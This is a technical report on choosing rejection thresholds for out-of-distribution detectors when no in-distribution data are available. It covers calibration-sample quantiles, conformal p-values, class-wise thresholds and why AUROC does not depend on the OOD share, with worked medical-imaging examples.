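# Setting rejection thresholds for out-of-distribution detectors without in-distribution data

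## Detector scores, thresholds and missing in-distribution data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier. It gives each input a score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold, so that a person can look at them. People usually set the threshold so that 95% of a sample of ordinary inputs pass. They can't do this if they have the model but no ordinary inputs.

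For a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier on T1-weighted MRI scans alone to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. If a technician sends it a T2-weighted scan, which shows the same brain with different contrast between tissues, the classifier still answers "Alzheimer's" or "normal", and the doctor has no sign that anything went wrong. The same would happen with an MRI scan of a heart or an abdomen, both of which Gutbrod and colleagues included among their test inputs. Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, start from a similar case, a cancer test in which erroneous data reach the model through causes such as faulty equipment, user mistakes and malicious intent.

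An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, and an OOD input comes from any other distribution. Under this broad definition, the T2-weighted scans are OOD, and so are T1-weighted scans from the scanner that Gutbrod and colleagues withheld from training. They put both kinds in a separate class, "covariate-shifted in-distribution", because the images change but the diagnoses stay the same. They still want detectors to separate these scans from the training distribution.

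### Scores, thresholds and operating points

A detector gives each input x a score, h(x). Throughout, a higher score means that the input is more likely to be OOD. One of the oldest scores uses the classifier's confidence. The classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is 1 minus the largest of them. A scan that gets 97% for "normal" and 3% for "Alzheimer's" has a score of 0.03, while one that gets 55% and 45% has a score of 0.45. The score is meant to be low for ordinary scans and high for strange ones, but networks are often confident about strange inputs too, so the scores of the two groups overlap and no threshold separates them perfectly.

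The detector rejects x when h(x) > t, where t is the threshold. Two rates describe what a given threshold does:

- the ID acceptance rate, A(t) = P(h(x) ≤ t | x is ID);
- the OOD rejection rate, R(t) = P(h(x) > t | x is OOD).

The pair (A, R) is the operating point. Raising the threshold lets through more good scans but also more bad ones, so A rises and R falls. The OOD share p is the proportion of the detector's inputs that are OOD. It depends on the clinic and its practices, not on the detector.

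An invented example with normal distributions makes these quantities easy to compute. Let the scores of ID inputs be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of OOD inputs normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, A(t) = Φ(t) and R(t) = 1 − Φ(t − 2) = Φ(2 − t). Some operating points:

| Threshold t | ID acceptance rate A | OOD rejection rate R |
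|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.645 | 95.0% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 15.9% |

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 scans through this detector and 50 of them are OOD, so p = 0.05. With a threshold of 1.645, the detector rejects about 32 of the 50 OOD scans. It also rejects 5% of the 950 in-distribution scans, which is 47 or 48.

The threshold 1.645 is meaningful only in relation to these score distributions. If another detector computed 10 + 3h(x) instead of h(x), it would rank all inputs in the same order and have the same operating points, but its threshold for accepting 95% of ID inputs would be about 14.9. Someone who sees only the formula for a score therefore cannot tell whether 1.645 is strict or lenient.

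Begon and Geurts also describe an ideal score, which is the density of x under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. In the normal example, the same ratio for a score s is exp(2s − 2). It increases with s and equals 1 at s = 1, so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio. A user with no ID or OOD inputs cannot estimate either density. Begon and Geurts therefore look for functions that should be low on ID inputs because of how the network learned, and they make no assumption about what OOD inputs look like.

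Papers differ in the sign of their scores and in what they call "positive", which makes their numbers easy to misread. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) rejects inputs above the threshold, the convention used here. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives ID inputs the higher scores and rejects inputs below the threshold. Multiplying the score and the threshold by −1 converts one convention into the other. In this report, "positive" always means OOD.

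Alongside the area under the ROC curve, papers most often report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is 1 minus the OOD rejection rate at that threshold, or 36.1% in the normal example. Chen and colleagues report the rejection rate instead. Their detector, attached to a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, rejected 94.53% of a set of house-number images while accepting 95% of the ID photographs, for an FPR95 of 5.47%.

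### What the user has to work with

How hard it is to set the threshold depends on what came with the model. It is easiest with a held-out ID sample, meaning inputs from the ID distribution that were not used in training. The user computes a score for each input and sets the threshold just above the lowest 95% of scores. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) assumes a similar setup. Its detector comes with a small labelled set from the ID distribution, used to build a typical feature vector for each class, and the threshold comes from a validation set.

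Sometimes only the training data are available. The user can still compute scores on them, but the network was fitted to these inputs and may well give them lower scores than it would give new ones. A threshold set from these scores can then reject more than 5% of new ID inputs.

In a harder case, which Begon and Geurts call sample-free, the user has the trained network but no inputs, ID or OOD. They assume "white-box" access, meaning the user can read the network's structure, its parameters and the values it computes at every layer. The user may not retrain or alter the network, since without data nobody could check whether the change did harm. The user also can't tune a detector's settings, for the same reason. Begon and Geurts see this case as practically useful, and also as a way to learn how much information about the ID distribution a network retains after ordinary training.

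The remaining case has become common with vision-language models, which learn from paired images and text to place an image and a matching description close together in one vector space. The user names the classes and needs no training images. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, do this for microscope slides of tissue. They put class names such as "lung adenocarcinoma", along with synonyms, into sentence templates, average the resulting text vectors for each class, and compare a new slide with each average. A slide that resembles none of the named classes is suspected to be OOD. Their full method also uses one example slide per class, but their text-only baseline needs only the names. With such a model, the user's list of names defines what counts as ID, regardless of which images the developer trained the model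 on.

Researchers have developed scores that need no ID data, for users who have only the network or only the class names, but the usual way of setting the threshold still requires ID data. Wang and colleagues compute their score from the weights of the classifier's last layer and the input's features, and offer the method for settings where privacy rules out access to training data. Yet they describe the threshold as one that usually accepts a high proportion of ID data, such as 95%. With a standard network on the image collection ImageNet, they report an average FPR95 of 41.82% over five OOD datasets, which they could measure because they had ImageNet's images. A hospital or company that has only the network has no obvious way to set the threshold to that operating point. In the pathology work, Kahya and colleagues follow what they call standard practice and set the threshold so that 95%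 of ID samples pass, but a user who has only two class names has no ID samples to do this with.

Researchers in this field more often complain about missing OOD data than missing in-distribution data. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more common problem. Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as a level at which they clip unusually large values inside the network, and researchers usually choose these settings using a dataset they have declared to be OOD. Mondal and colleagues found that the choice of dataset changes FPR95 enough to alter the ranking of detectors. Their method leaves a few classes out of the training data, trains a new copy of the network on the rest, and treats the left-out classes as OOD. They repeat this with different classes and apply the settings that work best on average to the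 original network. The method requires the original training data, so it cannot be used in the sample-free setting.

Missing OOD data and missing ID data also cause different problems. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs requires no OOD inputs. In the normal example, a user with plenty of good scans could find the threshold of 1.645 without ever having seen a bad one, but would not know that the detector then catches 63.9% of the bad scans. A user with only bad scans could estimate the 63.9% but not how many good scans the detector rejects.

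### Why in-distribution data go missing

Begon and Geurts give four reasons why ID data may be unavailable by the time somebody wants to add a detector. Privacy rules may forbid sharing, as with medical or personal data. The dataset may be too large to distribute easily. A company may not want its competitors to have it. Or the data may no longer exist, through carelessness or lack of storage. They add that developers tend to release models "as is", without having thought about OOD inputs at training time, so the need for ID data arises when it is too late to keep any. Chen and colleagues cite privacy and security, particularly for datasets that businesses have assembled for their own use.

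The first two reasons both apply to a recent radiology model. In *Curia*, Dancette, Khlaut and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose model on more than 200 million CT and MRI images, 130 terabytes in all, from about 150,000 examinations that a private hospital performed between 2019 and 2022. They announced a public release of the base model's weights. They acknowledge that data from a single centre may reflect its imaging protocols, equipment supplier and local patients. A second hospital that downloads the weights would have good reason to ask how far its own scans differ from the originals, but it cannot score the originals to find out. It may still have some ID data, however, because *Curia* needs a small additional classifier for each task. A hospital that trains one on its own labelled scans can hold some of them back as a calibration sample, meaning ID inputs kept out of training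 and used to set the threshold.

Most work on OOD thresholds concerns images, but language models offer clearer examples of weights released without training data. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-OSS models under a permissive licence but, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes, did not release the information behind their architecture and training. Such releases are usually called "open-weight" rather than "open-source", which implies that the developer also releases the training data or at least a sufficiently detailed account of them.

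Models released without their training data account for a growing share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the 2,875 models that ranked among the platform's 200 most downloaded in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. Models whose developers had disclosed the training data and made them available accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. The share going to models with undisclosed training data rose from 9.8% to 43.1% over the same period.

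These figures are only loosely related to the threshold problem. They cover every type of model, including text and image generators, and they count downloads, many of which never lead to a working system. A user who lacks the training set can also sometimes collect new ID inputs. Even so, the figures suggest that the sample-free setting matters in practice.

### Two claims about measuring a detector without data

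Begon and Geurts argue that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the most relevant measure of their detectors' performance. Most papers, they note, report the OOD rejection rate at a fixed ID acceptance rate, but their setting has no ID samples, so they call placing the threshold at a given acceptance rate "a challenge in itself". The ROC curve plots the OOD rejection rate against the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected, over all thresholds. They add that it does not depend on the proportion of ID and OOD inputs, which is typically unknown, whereas precision-recall curves, a common alternative, do.

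The two claims in the passage support the same conclusion but concern different unknowns. The claim about thresholds concerns the distribution of ID scores, which a user without ID inputs does not know. The claim about ROC curves concerns the OOD share p. A hospital might know from its records that 5% of incoming scans are faulty but not know which threshold accepts 95% of the good ones. Another hospital with thousands of good scans could easily set that threshold without knowing p.

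The difficulty of placing a threshold is also not, by itself, a reason to favour AUROC in experiments. Begon and Geurts computed their AUROC values from the test sets of well-known image collections, so they had ID samples and could have computed the rejection rate at 95% acceptance from the same scores. Their objection does apply to someone who later deploys the network and cannot reproduce that operating point. Whether that person can still set a threshold depends on how much the network, the class names or the incoming inputs reveal about ID scores, which has to be examined case by case. The claim about ROC curves can be settled by a short proof.

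## What is needed to accept a fixed share of in-distribution inputs

To accept 95% of ID inputs, a user has to know the score that 95% of ID inputs do not exceed. Statisticians call it the 0.95-quantile of the ID scores. If F(t) is the share of ID inputs with a score of at most t, then F(t) is just the ID acceptance rate A(t), and the threshold for a chosen acceptance rate A is

t = F⁻¹(A),

the score at which F reaches A. If many ID inputs have exactly the same score, F may jump past A, and the user takes the lowest t for which F(t) is at least A.

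The threshold given by this formula does not depend on OOD inputs. In the normal example, the threshold is the 0.95-quantile, 1.645, and the detector rejects about 64% of OOD inputs, whose scores have a mean of 2. If that mean were 1, the detector would reject only 26% of OOD inputs, and if it were 4, it would reject 99%, but the threshold would be 1.645 in both cases. Setting the threshold requires ID scores or other information about how they are distributed.

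Some researchers choose the threshold with a rule that also needs OOD inputs. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, minimised the detection error, which is the average of the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected and the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. In the normal example, this rule gives a threshold of 1 and accepts 84.1% of ID inputs, so about three times as many good scans go to a person as with 95% acceptance.

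DeVries and Taylor noted that the literature seldom discussed how to choose a threshold, and they proposed a method for users who have no OOD inputs. The user runs the classifier on held-out, labeled ID inputs and treats the ones it misclassifies as OOD, since both kinds tend to receive low confidence. They tested this on three network designs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that also learned to output a separate confidence value. Choosing thresholds with misclassified images instead of real OOD images raised the detection error from 10.9% to 12.7%, from 9.7% to 10.6% and from 9.1% to 10.8%. The substitute thresholds were stricter than the best ones in every test, so the detectors rejected more ID and OOD inputs.

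This is a small drawback for a method that needs no OOD data. But unlike a quantile threshold, the method requires labeled ID inputs, and the classifier must get enough of them wrong. A classifier that is right 96% of the time makes only about 40 errors on 1,000 inputs. Someone who has only the network, and no ID data, cannot use the method.

### Why the network does not determine the threshold

No rule can work out the quantile from the network's parameters for every network. A rule that uses only the network and the score formula returns the same threshold whenever the network is the same. Suppose that two ID distributions could both have led to the same network, and that 95% of inputs from one score below the threshold but only 80% of inputs from the other do. The rule is then wrong for at least one of them, and a user without inputs cannot tell which distribution is the real one.

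Such pairs are easy to construct for simple classifiers. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes in the middle of the widest gap between them, so only the training inputs at the edges of the gap affect where the boundary goes. Suppose each input is a single number, negative for one class and positive for the other, and always at distance 1 or 3 from zero. The boundary is then at zero as long as the training data include an input from each class at distance 1. A detector that rejects everything within 2 of the boundary accepts 90% of ID inputs if 10% of them lie at distance 1, but only 60% if 40% of them do, even though the trained classifier is the same in both cases.

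A neural network has many more parameters and retains much more about its training data, so fewer ID distributions could plausibly have produced it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out useful estimates. But any estimate must assume something about how ID scores behave, and a user without ID inputs cannot check that assumption.

Even a small error in the assumed ID scores changes how many inputs the detector accepts. Suppose someone sets the threshold at 1.645, assuming that ID scores have mean 0, but all scores, ID and OOD, are actually 0.5 higher. The detector still ranks inputs the same way, so its AUROC is unchanged, but it accepts only 87.4% of ID inputs instead of 95%. Of the 950 good scans in the hospital's 1,000, it rejects about 120 instead of 47 or 48. It also catches more bad scans, 80% instead of 64%. If all scores are instead 0.5 lower than assumed, the detector accepts 98.4%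 of good scans but catches only 44% of bad ones (22 out of 50). The staff would probably notice extra rejections because somebody has to look at them, but they could easily miss a drop in detections because nobody reviews the scans that pass.

### Estimating the threshold from a calibration sample

With a calibration sample, the user can replace F by its estimate. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSDE*, write the usual rule as a formula. With the sign of their scores reversed, it amounts to

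t̂ = the lowest t for which F̂(t) ≥ 0.95, where F̂(t) = (number of calibration scores ≤ t) / n,

and n is the number of calibration scores. The user sorts the scores and picks one near the top.

Another sample would have given a different threshold and a different acceptance rate. If ID scores have a continuous distribution, how much the rate varies depends only on n and on the rank of the score used as the threshold. This is because replacing each ID score by the share of ID inputs that score no higher gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original distribution. If the user sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores, the true acceptance rate is the k-th lowest of n such random numbers. It follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1). Its standard deviation is roughly √(A(1 − A)/n), which at a 95% target is 2.2 percentage points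 for n = 100 and 0.7 points for n = 1,000.

For an average acceptance rate of at least 95%, a user with 100 scores should therefore set the threshold at the 96th lowest. The 95th gives an average of only 95/101, or 94.1%. A user has only one sample of scores, however, and the acceptance rate it leads to can fall below the average. With the threshold at the 96th lowest of 100 scores, 44% of samples lead to an acceptance rate below 95%, and about 2.4% lead to one below 90%.

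A more cautious user can ask for 95% confidence that the acceptance rate is at least 95%. This requires at least 59 scores, with the threshold set at the highest of them. The acceptance rate falls short of 95% only if all 59 scores lie below the true 95th percentile. Each score does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95^59, or 0.0485. With 58 scores it is 0.051, which is slightly above the 5% limit.

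This caution reduces the number of OOD inputs detected, because a threshold at the highest score is usually well above the 0.95-quantile. A larger sample allows a threshold further down the list, at the 2nd highest of 100 scores or the 39th highest of 1,000. The table's last column gives the OOD rejection rate in the normal example when the acceptance rate equals the average in the column before it.

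| Calibration scores | Standard deviation when aiming for 95% on average | Average acceptance rate when the user wants 95% confidence of at least 95% | OOD rejection rate in the normal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.8 points | 98.3% | 45% |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 98.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 96.1% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 95.4% | 63% |

With perfect knowledge of the ID distribution, the last column would show 64%. A thousand scores give a result fairly close to that, and 59 are few enough that many users might be able to collect them after a model's release. A stricter target, such as 99% acceptance with 95% confidence, raises the minimum from 59 scores to 299.

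All these figures apply when the calibration inputs are independent draws from the ID distribution. Fifty-nine scans from one afternoon, or 59 slices of one patient's brain, do not meet this condition.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn scores into statements with guaranteed error rates. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to detection. With the sign of their scores reversed, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

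u(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ h(x)) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means that few ID inputs scored as high as x. The user rejects x when u(x) is at most 0.05. If x is an ID input, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking, so the probability of rejecting it is at most 5%. With 100 calibration scores, this means rejecting inputs that score above the 96th lowest, which is the threshold calculated above. With fewer than 19 scores, the detector cannot reject any input at this level, because the lowest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), is above 0.05.

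The p-value has the advantage of a fixed scale. For any given input, the detectors h(x) and 10 + 3h(x) produce the same p-value, even though their thresholds differ. Geng and colleagues use this property to combine seven networks whose scores have different ranges. They calculate a p-value for each network and correct for the number of tests, because an ID input has seven chances to look unusual.

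Bates and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples from one that holds for the sample a user has. Their example is a company that has paid for one expensive dataset and will use it to judge many future inputs. If the sample contains unusually low scores, the detector will reject too many ID inputs for as long as the company keeps the threshold. They connect the second, stronger guarantee to tolerance regions, an older topic in statistics. The calculation with 59 scores belongs to this topic.

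That calculation holds for a threshold rule the user fixed in advance. A user who changes the threshold after seeing the results needs a guarantee that covers all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues provide one by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, one of their corrections raises a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.038, so rejecting an input takes stronger evidence.

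A user who cares more about wasted reviews than about the acceptance rate can use the same p-values. In the hospital example, about 60% of the scans sent for review at a threshold of 1.645 are good. To limit this share to, say, 10%, the hospital can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m scans from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and rejects the k scans with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average over calibration samples and batches, at most 10% of the rejected scans are good. The hospital does not need to know the OOD share, but it still needs ID scores to calculate the p-values.

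In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the Beta distribution on real images. They divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. From each set they derived a rule meant to reject 10% of ID inputs, then measured its actual rejection rate on all the other photographs. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

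Novello and colleagues also note that published results for detectors can be too optimistic because they depend on finite ID test sets. Their "conformal AUROC" corrects for this. At every threshold, they replace the measured share of rejected ID inputs with a higher figure, chosen so that with 99% confidence the true share does not exceed it at any threshold, and then recalculate the area under the curve. For 18 detectors from a standard benchmark, AUROC fell by roughly 1 or 2 points. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training example fell from 90.70% to 89.69% on the OOD images most similar to CIFAR-10.

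Novello and colleagues note that researchers often claim a new method is the best by a fraction of a point, which is less than the correction. But the correction hardly affects the ranking because it is nearly the same for every detector. It lowered the softmax score from 87.68% to 86.56% and a close variant from 87.65% to 86.55%. The corrected values are deliberately conservative and not necessarily closer to the truth.

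Conformal calibration guarantees nothing about OOD inputs. A detector that scored inputs at random would also accept 95% of ID inputs, but it would catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

### Inputs already used in training or tuning

The conformal argument depends on a new ID input being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it fails when calibration uses the network's training inputs.

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, design their detector around this restriction. The detector combines measurements from every layer of a network. They use the training data to put these measurements on a common scale and separate validation data to compute the final p-value, which preserves the error guarantee. To compare their detector with earlier ones, they followed the benchmark's protocol and used only training data,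 which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. The detection results were not meaningfully different in additional experiments with held-out data.

The benchmark protocol hides the error that can result from setting a threshold on training data. Haroush and colleagues explain that the benchmark sets the threshold on the in-distribution test set, so every detector accepts the intended 95% of those inputs by construction. A user who has to set the threshold before seeing the test inputs cannot correct it this way.

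Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, compared choosing a threshold on data also used to tune the classifier with choosing it on held-out data. They trained classifiers to sort requests to a dialogue system by intent, such as checking a bank balance, and to reject requests that fit no known intent. They first used the whole validation set both to tune the classifier and to choose the threshold. They then kept a third of the ID validation requests out of the tuning and chose the threshold on that third. In both cases they also had some OOD requests, and they chose the threshold that maximised the sum of ID accuracy and the OOD rejection rate. The experiment therefore does not directly test a threshold set at a 95% quantile, but that rule and the one they used both depend on validation scores resembling those of new inputs.

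They compared four scores on seven datasets. Besides the softmax score, they used an energy score, which combines all the classifier's raw outputs, and two distance-based scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class, allowing for the spread within the class. The cosine score compares the input's features with those of the most similar validation example. The table shows results on CLINC, a dataset with 150 intents. Accuracy is the share of all test requests, ID and OOD, that the system handled correctly.

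| Score | Accuracy, threshold from tuning data | Accuracy, threshold from held-out data | AUROC, tuning data | AUROC, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.1% | 90.9% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Energy | 90.6% | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 92.1% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Cosine | 52.3% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

With the cosine score, the detector ranked test requests equally well in both arrangements, but the bad threshold made the system much less accurate. The test set had 4,500 ID requests and 1,000 OOD requests, so an accuracy of 52.3% means the system accepted and correctly classified at most 64% of the ID requests. On a banking dataset with a quarter of the classes left out as OOD, accuracy with the cosine score was 36.3% when the threshold was set on the tuning data and 83.6% when it was set on held-out data.

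Khosla and Gangadharaiah suspect that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation requests. Their plot of Mahalanobis scores on CLINC supports this, since no ID request in the tuning data appeared to have a distance above 3,000, but a substantial number of ID test requests did. A threshold at the 95% quantile of the tuning data would have rejected all of those. The cosine score may also have been distorted because it compares each request with the validation set, where a validation request that is still included matches itself perfectly. This would explain why the cosine score separated ID from OOD requests without a single error in the tuning data of all seven datasets. Holding back a third of the validation data solved most of the problem, which was small for the softmax and energy scores to begin with.

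### When the mix of classes changes

Even a threshold from a good calibration sample can become wrong later, because the overall acceptance rate is an average over classes. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares of the classes among ID inputs, and A₁(t), A₂(t) and so on are their acceptance rates, then

A(t) = π₁A₁(t) + π₂A₂(t) + …

Suppose that a detector for brain scans accepts 98% of scans from healthy people and 90% of scans from people with Alzheimer's disease. If there are five healthy people for every three patients, it accepts 95% of scans overall. At a memory clinic where three quarters of the scans come from patients, the same detector accepts 92%. The share of in-distribution scans it rejects rises from 5% to 8% only because the mix of people has changed.

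*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measured how much acceptance rates differ between classes under a single threshold meant to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It tested several scores on seven trained classifiers. For the score based on the classifier's largest raw output, the rates ranged from 91.2% to 97.5% on a CIFAR-10 network, from 75.9% to 100% on a network for 43 types of German traffic sign, and from 72.9% to 100% on an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes. With another score, the detector accepted 0.8% of the images in one traffic-sign class.

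Guarrera and colleagues then simulated random changes in the mix of classes for the CIFAR-10 network. The larger the change, the further the overall rejection rate moved from 5%, typically by about one percentage point. That is less than the error from a calibration sample of 100, but they argue that it still matters, since most inputs are ID and one point can mean many extra rejections. They also warn that an attacker could send inputs from a class with a low acceptance rate to overwhelm the people who review rejections. For the traffic-sign and ImageNet networks, acceptance rates differ enough between classes that a change in the mix could shift the overall rejection rate much more.

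To fix this, Guarrera and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class that the classifier predicts. On the CIFAR-10 network, this brought the acceptance rates of all ten classes to between 94.9% and 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. The Beta distribution implies a standard deviation of 0.3 points on new data, even with 5,000 calibration images per class, so they presumably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds. Separate thresholds should still make the rates more equal on new data, though not to this degree. They also raised the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted, from 39% to 42% on this network and from 57% to 65% on the ImageNet one.

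Setting a separate threshold for each class also multiplies the ID data needed. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that a class with very few examples gives no meaningful threshold. At 59 calibration images per class, the ImageNet network would need 59,000. Separate thresholds also correct only for changes in the mix of classes. If a hospital buys a new scanner that raises the scores of all healthy brains, the threshold for healthy brains will be wrong, and the hospital will need a new calibration sample from that scanner.

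## The ROC curve and the unknown share of out-of-distribution inputs

An ID acceptance rate and an OOD rejection rate describe a detector at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows both rates at every threshold, so a researcher can compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve came from signal detection theory and is now widespread in medical diagnostics, according to *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024).

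### From nine scores to a curve

Suppose the Alzheimer's classifier receives five ID scans and four OOD scans, and the detector uses the softmax score. The ID scans score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.31, and the OOD scans score 0.12, 0.27, 0.38 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector rejects nothing. Lowering the threshold past an OOD score adds 1/4 to the OOD rejection rate R, and lowering it past an ID score adds 1/5 to 1 − A, the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected.

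| Threshold | Newly rejected scan | ID inputs wrongly rejected (1 − A) | OOD rejection rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.38 | OOD, 0.45 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.31 | OOD, 0.38 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.27 | ID, 0.31 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.20 | OOD, 0.27 | 20% | 75% |
| 0.12 | ID, 0.20 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.08 | OOD, 0.12 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.05 | ID, 0.08 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.02 | ID, 0.05 | 80% | 100% |
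| 0 | ID, 0.02 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the last column on the vertical axis against the one before it on the horizontal axis. With so few scores, it is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the detector separated the two groups perfectly, the curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then right, and the area under it would be 1. The curve of a detector that scored inputs at random would follow the diagonal on average, giving an area of 0.5.

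Each ID scan adds one column to the area. The column is a fifth wide, and its height is the share of OOD scans that score higher than that ID scan. For the ID scan at 0.31 the height is 0.5, because two of the four OOD scans score higher. For the one at 0.20 it is 0.75, and for the other three it is 1. The area is therefore

(0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.85.

The area is also the share of pairs, each with one ID scan and one OOD scan, in which the OOD scan has the higher score. Five ID scans and four OOD scans make 20 pairs, and the detector ranks 17 of them correctly, which again gives 0.85. The three exceptions are the ID scan at 0.31 paired with the OOD scans at 0.12 and 0.27, and the ID scan at 0.20 paired with the OOD scan at 0.12.

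A tie counts as half a correct pair. If the OOD scan at 0.27 had scored 0.20 instead, the threshold would move past both it and the ID scan at 0.20 in one step, and the curve would rise diagonally there. The column under the diagonal would have an average height of 0.625, bringing the area under the curve to 0.825, or 16.5 correct pairs out of 20.

With large samples the columns become very thin and the sum becomes an integral. If f(t) is the density of the ID scores, then

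AUROC = ∫ R(t) f(t) dt.

For an ID input with score t, R(t) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher. The integral averages R(t) over all ID inputs, so AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) notes that AUROC is equivalent to the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

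In the normal example, OOD scores have mean 2 and ID scores have mean 0, both with variance 1. A random OOD score minus a random ID score is then normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

Published AUROC values have the same interpretation. Begon and Geurts built a score by adding up several simpler ones. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an average AUROC of 88.86% against Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs from other classes. This means that in roughly 89 of 100 random pairs with one photograph from each dataset, the Tiny ImageNet photograph scored higher.

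### Why the OOD share cancels

Suppose a detector receives N inputs, of which pN are OOD and (1 − p)N are ID. At threshold t it rejects pN × R(t) of the OOD inputs on average. To get the vertical coordinate of the ROC curve, we divide by the number of OOD inputs:

pN × R(t) / (pN) = R(t).

It also rejects (1 − p)N × (1 − A(t)) of the ID inputs. Dividing by the number of ID inputs gives the horizontal coordinate:

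(1 − p)N × (1 − A(t)) / ((1 − p)N) = 1 − A(t).

The OOD share p cancels in both rates, so changing it does not move any point on the curve or change the area under it. The proof requires only that p is neither 0 nor 1, because if either group were empty, one of the rates would be undefined.

Counting pairs leads to the same conclusion. If each of the four OOD scans appeared twice, the detector would rank 34 of the 40 pairs correctly, which is again 0.85.

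Richardson and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They drew 10,000 scores at a time, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of three simulated classifiers. The median AUROC of each classifier was the same at all three ratios.

A small number of OOD inputs makes the AUROC estimate noisier. In the normal example, its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points with 5,000 inputs of each kind, and about 1.3 points with 9,900 ID and 100 OOD inputs. The estimates centre on 0.92 in both cases.

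Independence from p is useful for benchmarks because a benchmark's OOD share usually just reflects the sizes of its datasets. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the test set of SVHN, a collection of house-number images, has 26,032. Pooling them gives an OOD share of 72%, far higher than a hospital would see.

### Measures that change with the OOD share

Staff who review rejected scans will want to know how many of them are really OOD. Researchers call this share precision. Using the same counts as in the proof,

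precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)(1 − A)).

The denominator includes rejected inputs from both groups, so p does not cancel. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector handles correctly, also mixes the groups:

accuracy = pR + (1 − p)A.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which here is the OOD rejection rate, over all thresholds. The area under the curve is the precision averaged over thresholds set at each OOD input's score. The next table gives these measures for the normal example, with precision and accuracy calculated at a threshold of 1.645, where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and rejects 64% of OOD inputs.

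| OOD share p | Precision | Accuracy | Area under the precision-recall curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 79% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 59% | 92% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 11% | 95% | 0.27 | 0.92 |

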